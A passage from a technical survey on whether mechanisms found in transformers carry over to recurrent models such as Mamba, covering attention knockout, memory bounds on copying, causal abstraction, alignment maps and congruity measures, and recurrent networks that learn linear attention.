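Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to repeat attention knockout on a trained Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. In a transformer, this experiment sets the attention weight between two positions to zero and measures the damage to the answer. Mamba's convolution and the nonlinearity after it made it hard to remove the connection between just two positions, so they replaced a token's input to the convolution and state with an average, which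 hid the token from every later position. They concede that this is less precise. Because it also affects the tokens in between, they couldn't make strong claims about what the final position does by itself.

Endy and colleagues cut single links by computing the hidden matrix and setting chosen entries to zero. They tested 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as who owns Beats Music, and applied each cut across nine consecutive layers. Cutting the final position's links to the subject's tokens in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The experiment is therefore possible in Mamba, but it requires computing the matrix, which the recurrence is designed to avoid.

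Cutting a link between tokens in Mamba may not remove the same thing as it does in a transformer. Endy and colleagues edit a matrix that applies after the convolution, which has already spread part of each token's content to the next few positions, and that content can still enter the state from there. They also found, but did not explain, that cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The link may have been suppressing the right answer, or the edit may have produced activations unlike any that occurred in training.

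They also ran an experiment based on the channels' decay rates, which have no counterpart in a standard attention head. They sorted each layer's channels by how slowly their memory fades and silenced one group at a time along the path from the subject to the final position. Silencing the slowest third did about as much damage as silencing all of them, and silencing the fastest third did almost none.

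A cut is harder even to define in recurrent layers that edit their state. In *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, Rochau (2026) works out which recurrences are equivalent to masked linear attention with queries and keys that depend only on nearby tokens. Roughly, they are the ones whose state updates are all diagonal in one fixed coordinate system. The Mamba layers qualify, although separate decay rates may require a separate mask for each coordinate. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which overwrite old values, generally don't qualify, because the order of their updates matters. Kimi Delta Attention uses the same kind of update. If the updates are invertible, changing the coordinates at every token can still put such a layer into the form of linear attention, but the key at each position may then depend on all the text before it instead of only on nearby tokens.

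In a layer that fully replaces old values and has no decay, two tokens might share the key $(1,0)$ and have values 2 and then 5. The state goes from $(2,0)$ to $(5,0)$, and a query of $(1,0)$ returns 5. In the equivalent attention form, the first token has weight 0 and the second has weight 1. Setting the second weight to zero changes the output to 0, but skipping the second token's write changes it to 2, because nothing then erases the first value. In plain linear attention, both edits would change the output from 7 to 2. Both edits are reasonable ways to remove the second token's contribution, so a researcher who brings knockout over from transformers has to choose between them.

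### Why softmax attention does not fit

Everything so far depends on splitting the attention weight into two parts, one involving only the query and the other only the key. Softmax attention uses $\exp(q^\top k)$ (leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt D$), which no finite-dimensional feature map can split exactly.

In the three-token example, the exponential lets a softmax layer single out any one token. The query $(10,-10)$ gives scores of 10, −10 and 0, so nearly all the weight falls on the first token and the output is about 2.0001. The queries $(-10,10)$ and $(10,10)$ single out the second and third tokens in the same way. Unnormalised linear attention with these keys can't do this because the third key is the sum of the other two, so any query that scores 1 on the first key and 0 on the second must also score 1 on the third.

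No feature map $\phi$ with a finite number $C$ of dimensions can satisfy $\exp(q^\top k)=\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$ for all queries and keys. If one did, any table of these weights, with queries as rows and keys as columns, would be a product of two matrices with inner dimension $C$, so its rank would be at most $C$. (The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a linear combination of the others.) Now let queries and keys be single numbers, both running over $0,1,2,\dots,C$. The table has entries $e^{ij}=(e^i)^j$, which makes it a Vandermonde matrix. Because the numbers $e^i$ all differ, it has full rank, $C+1$, which contradicts the bound. Dividing each row by its sum, as softmax does, leaves the rank unchanged, so the same argument applies to the normalized weights.

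With infinitely many dimensions the split works, as Katharopoulos and colleagues noted when they introduced linear attention. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, write it out using the power series of the exponential:

$$\exp(q^\top k)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n!}(q^\top k)^n=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n!}\left(q^{\otimes n}\right)^\top k^{\otimes n}.$$

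The vector $k^{\otimes n}$ lists all products of $n$ entries of $k$, so it has $d^n$ entries if $k$ has $d$. Before normalisation, softmax attention is therefore a sum of infinitely many recurrent layers with increasingly large states. Linear attention without a feature map is the $n=1$ term.

Truncating the series makes the emulation approximate. In Mongaras and Larson's training runs, about ten terms came close to softmax. Testing this takes little compute in the attention form, where each term only raises a score to a power. The recurrent form is impractical because, for keys of 64 numbers, the tenth term alone needs a state with $64^{10}$ rows, about $10^{18}$. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), which builds on this work to improve Mamba-2, gives the same growth of $d^p$ for keys of $d$ numbers and an approximation of order $p$.

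The softmax denominator seems to matter less than the numerator. When Mongaras and Larson replaced it with the Euclidean length of the output vector, models of about 300 million parameters trained just as well on three text collections. So a recurrent layer has more trouble reproducing the sharp selection of tokens than the averaging.

Dao and Gu express the same limit as a property of the whole matrix of weights between positions. In a state space layer whose state holds $N$ numbers per channel, the block linking all positions after any given point to all positions before it has rank at most $N$. Suppose a hundred later positions must each attend to a different one of a hundred earlier tokens, as in copying. That block is then an identity matrix of rank 100, so a layer with $N=64$ can't produce it.

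### How much a fixed-size state can hold

Two results show that no update rule, even one unlike linear attention, lets a recurrent model avoid these limits on long enough inputs. Both depend only on the number of bits in the model's memory.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider copying a random string. After reading it, the model has only its state to work from, so a model with $|\mathcal S|$ possible states can produce at most $|\mathcal S|$ different copies. With $D$ letters there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$. The error rate must therefore satisfy

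$$\text{error}>1-\frac{|\mathcal S|}{D^L},$$

and the model fails on more than half of the strings if its memory is smaller than $L\log_2 D-1$ bits. Depth doesn't help, since the states of all layers count together.

The paper contrasts this with a hand-built two-layer transformer that finds the previous occurrence of the last $n$ tokens and outputs the token that followed. This extends the induction circuit from one token of context to several. It can go wrong only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For a random string of 1,000 letters and $n=8$, the chance is below one in 200,000. However, the transformer stores every token, and its memory grows with the text at nearly the lowest rate the bound allows.

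Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove a similar bound for softmax attention itself. Any algorithm that computes it token by token over $n$ tokens, even approximately, needs on the order of $nd$ bits of memory, provided the vector length $d$ is at least of order $\log n$. In their proof, Alice has a table of bits with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. She feeds the rows to the algorithm as values with nearly orthogonal keys, then sends Bob the contents of its memory. Bob enters a large multiple of one row's key as a query. Softmax puts almost all its weight on that row, so Bob can read any bit in it. Alice doesn't know in advance which bit he will choose, so her message must be large enough to hold the whole table.

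The condition on $d$ ensures that $n$ nearly perpendicular keys can fit in the space. With fewer dimensions, many keys must lie close together, and memory of order $d\,e^d$ is enough for text of any length. Both bounds apply to inputs with no structure that a model could use to compress them. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random letters, so a state of a given size can store more of it.

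Recall also depends on where the question appears. Bob's question comes last, as it does when a user pastes in a document and then asks about it, so the model has to store enough to answer any question. If the question comes first, the model can keep the answer and discard the rest. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) cites earlier work in which recurrent language models closed most of their gap in recall when the question preceded the text.

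For the company whose engineers monitor password copying, these bounds mean that the first step of the argument depends on text length. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A recurrent model with such a state could in principle emulate the transformer's copying on every test document of up to 2,000 tokens, but no choice of weights would let it do so on random text of 20,000 tokens. An explanation such as "the model can return any earlier token exactly" would pass all the short tests but be false for the long ones, much as the graph networks' explanations failed on larger graphs.

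Trained models usually fail well before that limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A random string of 1,000 letters takes about 4,700 bits, or about 150 32-bit numbers, and a Mamba of that size has a far larger state. It had room for the string but hadn't learned a way of copying that worked beyond the training length. The memory limit alone also can't explain why pretrained Mamba models, which predicted ordinary text better than transformers of similar size, were worse at finding a number in a phone book supplied in the prompt.

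Boesch and Wee separate the two kinds of failure in very small networks. Some of their recurrent layers could recall 32 key-value pairs but dropped to chance when they had to retrieve one of only four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. Accuracy was just as poor after the shortest stretch as after the longest, which suggests that the memory wasn't filling up. When they changed only the training, using a curriculum based on the distance between the pairs and the query, accuracy in the same architecture rose from 2.1% to 100%. The curriculum was unreliable, succeeding in seven of ten runs compared with one in ten without it, but a single success is enough to show that the state had room for the answer.

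## What it takes for two networks to have the same mechanism

The third step of the four-step argument claims that a network of architecture B has the mechanism researchers found in a network of architecture A. Testing that claim requires a standard for when two networks have the same mechanism. Researchers use several such standards, and two networks can meet one but not another.

### Four standards

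Suppose a reference network solves A 2 C 3 F 9 C by induction, with the link between C and 3 stored at the 3. A lookup table could give the same answers. There are $26\cdot25\cdot24\cdot10^3\cdot3$, or 46.8 million, sequences of three different letters, each followed by a digit, with one of the letters repeated at the end. A very wide network could implement this table with one neuron per sequence, active only on that sequence and connected to the right answer. Another network might differ from the reference only by storing the link between C and 3 one position later, at the F. Wang and colleagues found a one-position shift of this kind in Mamba. Linear attention and its rewritten form as a recurrence are a third pair to compare.

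The weakest standard is emulation, which requires $|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon$ for every input $x$ in a stated set. A more demanding one compares activations. If $H_f(x)$ and $H_g(x)$ are the activations of the two networks on $x$, their representations are similar when linear maps $P$ and $Q$ exist such that

$$\|P\,H_f(x)-H_g(x)\|\le\delta,\qquad \|Q\,H_g(x)-H_f(x)\|\le\delta.$$

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a two-way measure of this sort. A third standard requires one algorithm to match the intermediate steps of both networks, even when a researcher intervenes on those steps. The strictest standard requires each part of either circuit to have a counterpart in the other that performs the same kind of operation, connects to the corresponding parts, and responds the same way to interventions.

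| Standard | Lookup table and induction | Attention form and recurrence | Fact stored at the 3 and at the F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Yes, on the listed sequences | Yes | Yes |
| Similar representations | In one direction only | Between layers, but not inside the layer | Yes, if the maps can combine positions |
| Same algorithm | Not if the algorithm stores each pair separately | Yes, unless the algorithm includes pairwise weights | Yes |
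| Same parts in the same roles | No | For whole layers only | Only if a part's role doesn't include its position |

The lookup table shows why similarity must require linear maps in both directions. The table has a separate neuron for every sequence, so a linear map can assign any vector to each sequence and reproduce any other network's activations. No linear map works in reverse, because the reference network has far too few activations to recover the table's 46.8 million independent neurons.

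The ranking is only approximate. Two networks could run the same algorithm but encode its variables in ways that no linear map relates, and two networks can have similar features without using them in the same computation. Still, the third standard comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether a mechanism carries over.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes "the same algorithm" precise. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables that each depend on some of the others through a fixed function. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are its intermediate results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require a translation $\tau$ of the variables and a translation $\omega$ of the interventions such that

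$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $\mathcal L_i$ is the network after the intervention, $\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding one, and Run computes all the variables. In other words, a researcher who edits the network and then translates the result gets the same values as one who makes the translated edit to the algorithm.

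One of their examples is an algorithm that receives four binary inputs and checks whether $(a_1=a_2)$ has the same truth value as $(a_3=a_4)$. It stores the two comparisons as $B_1$ and $B_2$, then compares them. The network that implements it has four neurons in its first layer:

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

The first two neurons represent $B_1$, which is true when their values are equal, and the other two represent $B_2$ in the same way. On the input $(0,0,0,0)$, both comparisons are true, so the answer is "true". If we replace the values of the first two neurons with their values from a run on $(1,0,0,0)$, which are 1 and 0, $B_1$ becomes false while $B_2$ stays true. The algorithm therefore predicts "false", and the network's output changes to match.

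In this example each variable has its own group of neurons, which makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network. The general definition doesn't require such groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is. So a network that stores a fact at the 3 and one that stores it at the F can share an algorithm, because the researcher can pair the variable with a different position in each.

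A researcher also has to specify the algorithm. Any two networks with the same outputs share a trivial algorithm that goes from input to output in a single step. Saying that two networks "use the same algorithm" is therefore informative only if the algorithm has intermediate variables that the networks might have lacked.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons, so researchers first change coordinates. An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations $h$ into a new vector of the same length, in which some coordinates $K$ should represent the variable. To transfer the variable from a source input to a base input, they compute

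$$h'=\phi^{-1}\!\left(\phi(h^{\text{base}})\ \text{with coordinates } K \text{ taken from } \phi(h^{\text{source}})\right)$$

and run the rest of the network on $h'$. Distributed alignment search is a method that trains $\phi$ to make the resulting outputs match the algorithm's predictions. Its score, the interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out interventions for which they do match.

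### What an unrestricted alignment map can do

Because $\phi$ is trained to match the algorithm, a good score could reflect what $\phi$ has learned instead of what the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

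The proof relies on the freedom to choose where the inverse map sends vectors that mix two inputs. If every input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough $\phi$ can identify the input and put each of the algorithm's variables in a separate coordinate, along with enough information to tell which input it came from. When the researcher swaps one coordinate, the result is a vector that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this vector to any activation, including one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and in that case the map itself carries out the algorithm. Even the lookup table could match the induction algorithm in this way, although it never stores the pairs separately.

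Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned. Their main language task was indirect object identification, in which a model must continue a sentence like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave the bag to" with "Ann". The candidate algorithm stores whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to choose a name. They used Pythia models, a family of transformers available in several sizes and with versions saved throughout training. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These untrained models can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

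The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The learned maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so testing on new names, lengths or sentence types can expose some false matches. These tests can't catch every false match, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

### Linear maps

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations of the activation space. A linear map can't treat each input separately and send each mixture to an arbitrary point, so it is again possible to fail the test. On the largest Pythia model in the experiment, with 410 million parameters, accuracy with a linear map rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Accuracy with an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. In a small network trained on the equality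 task, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but much less reliably in the third. Nonlinear maps found them in all three layers, so those results gave no evidence about where the network computes them.

The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables are encoded nonlinearly, including work by Csordás and colleagues on how recurrent networks store sequences. If the induction algorithm can be found with a linear map in a transformer but not in a recurrent model, the recurrent model might use a different algorithm, or the same algorithm with nonlinearly encoded variables. Allowing nonlinear maps only for the recurrent model would make the comparison unfair, and allowing them for both models could make it meaningless.

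Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate with a thought experiment. Take a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and add a neuron that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect the output. Suppose its value is −3 for masculine and 3 for feminine, while the model's own direction for number has the value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" then give

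$$(-3,-1)\quad\text{and}\quad(3,-1),$$

and the model continues both with "is". A rotation can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying that coordinate from the second sentence to the first adds 3 to both numbers and gives $(0,2)$. The model now chooses "are", as if gender controlled the verb.

Real models don't contain such artificial neurons, but they often contain directions that separate inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found false matches of this kind when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score is therefore evidence for a shared algorithm only when other checks support it, such as a test of whether the variable's coordinates affect the output in normal operation.

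### Many explanations of one network

One network can fit many algorithms, even without a learned alignment map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these formulas have different intermediate steps.

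The researchers removed parts of the network and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

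As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a language task would rule out many more explanations, so these counts don't transfer to language models. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

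Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, and several explanations can do that equally well. The engineers who monitor password copying might accept having several explanations if all of them identified the same warning sign. But if the explanations placed the copying in different neurons, the engineers would build different monitors depending on which explanation they used.

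Non-uniqueness also makes the third standard ambiguous. If thousands of algorithms fit each of two networks, it may be easy to find one that fits both. Finding a shared algorithm is a much weaker result than finding that the two networks have the same set of possible explanations.

### Equivalence through shared implementations

Sun and Toneva base their definition on the stronger idea. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is an algorithm that abstracts a network's circuit, and an implementation is any setting of the network's functions that the algorithm abstracts under an allowed class of alignments. If $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ is the set of implementations of interpretation $A$, the distance between two interpretations is

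$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=d_H\!\left(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\right).$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ is the greatest distance from an implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. It is zero exactly when the sets coincide, apart from limiting cases.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a procedure they call congruity:

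1. In each network, find parts that don't affect the behaviour and alter them. The altered network is another implementation of whatever algorithm the original uses.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its altered version than to those of the second network. Score 1 if so and 0 if not. Then do the same starting from the second network.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, add all the scores to get $s$, and compute $1-|s/n-1|$.

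If the two networks are interchangeable, each check should score 1 about half the time, so the average $s/n$ is 1 and the congruity is also 1. If each network is always closer to its own altered version, $s/n$ is 2 and the congruity is 0. The procedure doesn't require working out what either algorithm is.

To calibrate it, Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions to a task with a known answer: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the solutions sort the list first. One of these then checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two solutions look for duplicates, one of them by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. They compiled each solution into a transformer and, for each one, trained 100 varied transformers to implement it,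 with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048.

Congruity was high between networks with the same solution and lower between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding solutions. So congruity can measure partial similarity, at least for networks trained to follow known algorithms.

Sun and Toneva then measured congruity for indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity matched this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M was unusually close to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and they could not establish why.

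For this test, the alternative implementations were copies of each model with unused attention heads altered. A copy keeps all the weights that matter, so it might be closer to the original than the other model is, even if both models use the same algorithm. The high scores within each family suggest that this bias wasn't overwhelming.

### How far the definition reaches across architectures

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect their distance between interpretations with $d_{\text{repr}}$, the two-way linear measure of how much two networks' representations differ:

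$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}\ \le\ d_{\text{interp}}\ \le\ \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta .$$

The most important terms on the right are $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, which measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary. $\Delta$ bounds how much the networks' outputs differ, $\omega$ covers what the representations miss about the circuits, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ bounds how much a small change in the first circuit can alter its representation. A large enough difference in representations therefore rules out close equivalence, but a small one establishes close equivalence only if the other terms are also small. However, $\kappa$ is large for the kind of high-level explanation that might apply to several architectures.

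The terms $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are small only if linear maps can approximately recover each layer's activations from the final output, and the output from the activations. This condition can fail for recall. In the induction example, the middle of the network stores three key-value pairs, but the answer is one digit. Unless the output also contains traces of the other two pairs, no map can reconstruct those pairs from it, and the bounds become loose.

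The definitions don't refer to attention, so in principle they apply to recurrent models. But the distance only compares implementations that share a set of variables, which in practice means they share an architecture. To compare a transformer with a recurrent model, a researcher has to choose one of the architectures and check whether it can implement both interpretations. Sun and Toneva suggest choosing the circuit whose implementations vary least, provided it can implement both interpretations.

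Emulation proofs can help with this condition. The virtual-node network that handles nodes one at a time computes every pairwise weight, so such a network can implement an explanation based on those weights. A recurrent model with a fixed-size state cannot copy long random text exactly, so for that task the comparison would have to be made on the transformer. In either case, the proof shows only where the comparison can be made and does not determine its result.

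Congruity can be measured between models with different architectures, because it requires only activations and some parts to alter. Sun and Toneva have tested it only on transformers, though. The choice of parts determines the level at which congruity compares algorithms, so altering whole layers in Mamba could give a different answer from altering single channels. The comparison could also miss a shared algorithm if it matched activations position by position and one model stored its facts one position later than the other.

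### How much transformers differ from each other

GPT-2 and Pythia both use softmax attention, yet their circuits for the same task differ. The size of that difference provides a baseline for comparisons between architectures. A congruity of 0.13 between a single transformer and a single Mamba model would not be evidence of an effect of architecture, because two transformers can differ just as much. A useful study would need several models of each kind, preferably trained on the same data.

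Other evidence is mixed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have found induction heads and several other specialised heads in multiple language models. It also describes a study by Zhong and colleagues in which two models, trained from different starting weights, developed different circuits for modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2). Retraining the same architecture can measure such variation, but Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears after retraining.

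Even the modular-addition result depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues called the two mechanisms the Clock and the Pizza, and later work associated them with learned and uniform attention respectively. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that these are different algorithms. The study grouped all the neurons that contribute to the same representation and examined the shape of their joint activations, rather than interpreting each neuron separately. Across hundreds of circuits, the shapes in the two kinds of network were equivalent. The individual neurons can still differ, so the networks may share an algorithm without meeting the part-by-part standard.

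Some differences between transformers follow from their design. In many newer models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, so ablating that set disrupts all of those heads. In GPT-2, each head has its own keys and values, so nothing corresponds to the shared set. A part-by-part comparison would find a difference even if both models used induction for recall.

One way around this is to search for shared circuits directly. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train a sparse circuit to account for computation across all layers of two vision models at once. Such a method does not assume that the two models have matching parts, but researchers still have to show that the common description reflects what each model does by itself.

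### Multiple realizability

Philosophers of mind have long debated the multiple realizability thesis, which holds that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. For example, a belief or a memory might occur in a human brain, an alien with a different biology, or a machine. Hilary Putnam defended the thesis in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states of a computing machine, which depend on what the machine does and not on what it is made of. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard deep neural networks as the most plausible artificial examples of multiple realizability so far, since some of them perform sophisticated cognitive tasks.

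To assess the thesis, we need an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Early accounts, as Geiger and colleagues describe them, required only a mapping from physical states to computational states that preserved the transitions between them. Critics objected that this makes implementation trivial, because ordinary objects would then implement far too many computations. David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition: the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction develops this idea, but the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps shows that the triviality problem can return even when the test includes interventions. Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching the question through generalisation and prediction, and the maps that failed on new names would do badly by that measure.

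A second debate concerns what follows if the thesis is true. McGrath and Russin accept that psychological states can't be identified with types of brain state, because the same psychological state can have many physical forms. But they reject the conclusion that researchers can and should study the mind without studying the brain. Philosophers often treat these two conclusions as one.

They use chess as an example. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer, so size and shape can't be what makes a piece a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from what the pieces are made of, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game would be helped by noticing that the eight pieces in the front row look alike. Physical details can be evidence about function even when other details could have served the same function.

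This distinction bears on an objection to neural networks as models of thought. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such networks could at best be "mere implementations" of symbolic computation, and so had little to teach psychology. McGrath and Russin agree that a network might implement, for example, the syntactic structures that linguists describe, and that its success would then support the linguists' theories instead of replacing them. But the details could still show which syntactic operations the network uses, and whether it could learn them or needed them built in. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale drew the opposite conclusion to Fodor's and rejected multiple realization. McGrath and Russin argue that Bechtel and Mundale made the same mistake of tying multiple realization to psychology's independence from neuroscience.

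McGrath and Russin trace part of the disagreement to two meanings of "implementation". In the strict sense, the description specifies every step in advance, as the rules of chess do, and changing a rule makes it a different game. In the looser sense common in cognitive science, the description is incomplete, and an implementation can fill in or revise it. "The model stores the key with its value and looks it up later" is a description of the looser kind, because it doesn't specify whether the record sits at the value or one position later, or whether later records can overwrite it. A recurrent model could fit this description and still differ from a transformer in those details.

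## Whether training finds the emulating construction

The second step of the four-step argument is that a trained network of architecture B uses the construction from the emulation proof, or something close to it. This holds automatically for linear attention and its recurrence, because the two forms share their weights. In other cases, training has to find the construction. Some researchers have trained recurrent networks from random weights and then looked for the construction inside them. Others have converted trained transformers into recurrent models, which start with most of the transformer's weights and often learn to match its activations.

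### Recurrent networks that learned linear attention

The best evidence that training can find an emulating construction comes from Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*. They studied a simple recurrent layer,

$$h_t=\lambda\odot h_{t-1}+g^{\text{in}}(x_t),\qquad y_t=D\,g^{\text{out}}(h_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit of the state $h_t$ has its own fixed decay rate, which is an entry of $\lambda$. Each gate $g$ multiplies one linear function of its input by another, and the matrix $D$ combines the results. The layer has no built-in queries, keys or values.

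The construction makes this layer compute linear attention without the normaliser. Suppose that queries, keys and values have two entries each. For every token, the input gate forms the four products $v_1k_1$, $v_1k_2$, $v_2k_1$ and $v_2k_2$. Four units with a decay rate of 1 forget nothing, so they accumulate these products into totals $S_{11}$, $S_{12}$, $S_{21}$ and $S_{22}$. Two units with a decay rate of 0 keep nothing from the past, so they hold only the current query. The output gate multiplies the totals by the query's entries, and $D$ adds up the results:

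$$y_1=S_{11}q_1+S_{12}q_2,\qquad y_2=S_{21}q_1+S_{22}q_2.$$

The emulating construction takes $d^2+d$ units for vectors of length $d$. A smaller version is possible because different keys and queries can produce the same function. If the value matrix is invertible, one can set the keys equal to the values and adjust the queries to compensate. The table of totals is then symmetric, so $d(d+1)/2+d$ units are enough.

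To test whether training finds these weights, Zucchet and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 100 units to reproduce the outputs of a linear-attention layer with random weights and $d=4$. They did not show the network the layer's queries, keys or values. After training, they could remove 86 of the 100 units without changing what the network computed. Of the remaining 14, ten had a decay rate of 1 and four had a rate of 0, which is exactly what the compact construction needs.

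They also checked what the units computed. Linear maps almost perfectly recovered the teacher's key-value products from the ten memory units and its queries from the other four. Both layers only multiply and add, so each processes a single token by computing a polynomial. The student's polynomial coefficients were nearly identical to the teacher's. Comparing coefficients covers every possible input, not just those tried in a behavioural test.

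In a second experiment there was no teacher to imitate. The network saw 12 pairs of vectors related by $y=Wx$, with a new matrix $W$ for each sequence, and had to predict the $y$ that belongs to a new $x$. Earlier work had shown that linear attention learns to answer with

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{12}y_t\,x_t^\top x_{\text{new}},$$

which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size $\eta$. The recurrent network learned the same formula. Its main coefficients were 0.068, as in the best possible single step, and the other terms were negligible. Here the two architectures converged because the same solution was good for both, which is what the universality hypothesis predicts.

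### Where training found something else

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, can also implement linear attention in a single layer. But its gates pass their inputs through S-shaped functions, so the construction needs some weights small enough to keep those functions almost linear, and large output weights to compensate. Training didn't find this configuration. In Zucchet and colleagues' tests, LSTMs imitated the teacher about as poorly as GRUs, a related design that can't implement linear attention. Adding an input gate like the one in the construction to another recurrent design, the LRU, made its imitation much more accurate.

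A network's performance was also a poor guide to the mechanism it had learned. The GRU did best on the regression task of the networks compared, although its design was the least like attention.

The most relevant exception for the password example is associative recall. Zucchet and colleagues report in their main text that their networks learned an algorithm similar to linear attention for this task, but their appendix shows that this depended on the kind of gate. The layer described above, with gates at its input and output, learned a different solution that needs far fewer units. It assigned a number to each key and a memory unit to each possible value. When a pair appeared, the unit for its value stored the number of its key. To answer a query, the network compared the queried key's number with every stored number and chose the value whose unit matched.

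This works because each key and each value occurred only once per sequence in training. Suppose that the keys A, C and F have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the network reads A 2 C 2 F 9. The unit for the value 2 holds $1+2=3$, and so does the unit for 9. When the network is queried with F, the two values tie, whereas linear attention with a separate direction for each key would return 9. The two mechanisms agree on every sequence of the kind used in training but disagree when two keys share a value, for example when two accounts in a document have the same password.

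A variant in which the current input multiplies the state directly, as in Mamba, came much closer to linear attention on the same task. A small change to the gates therefore changed which algorithm training found, even though both versions could implement linear attention.

### Converting a trained transformer

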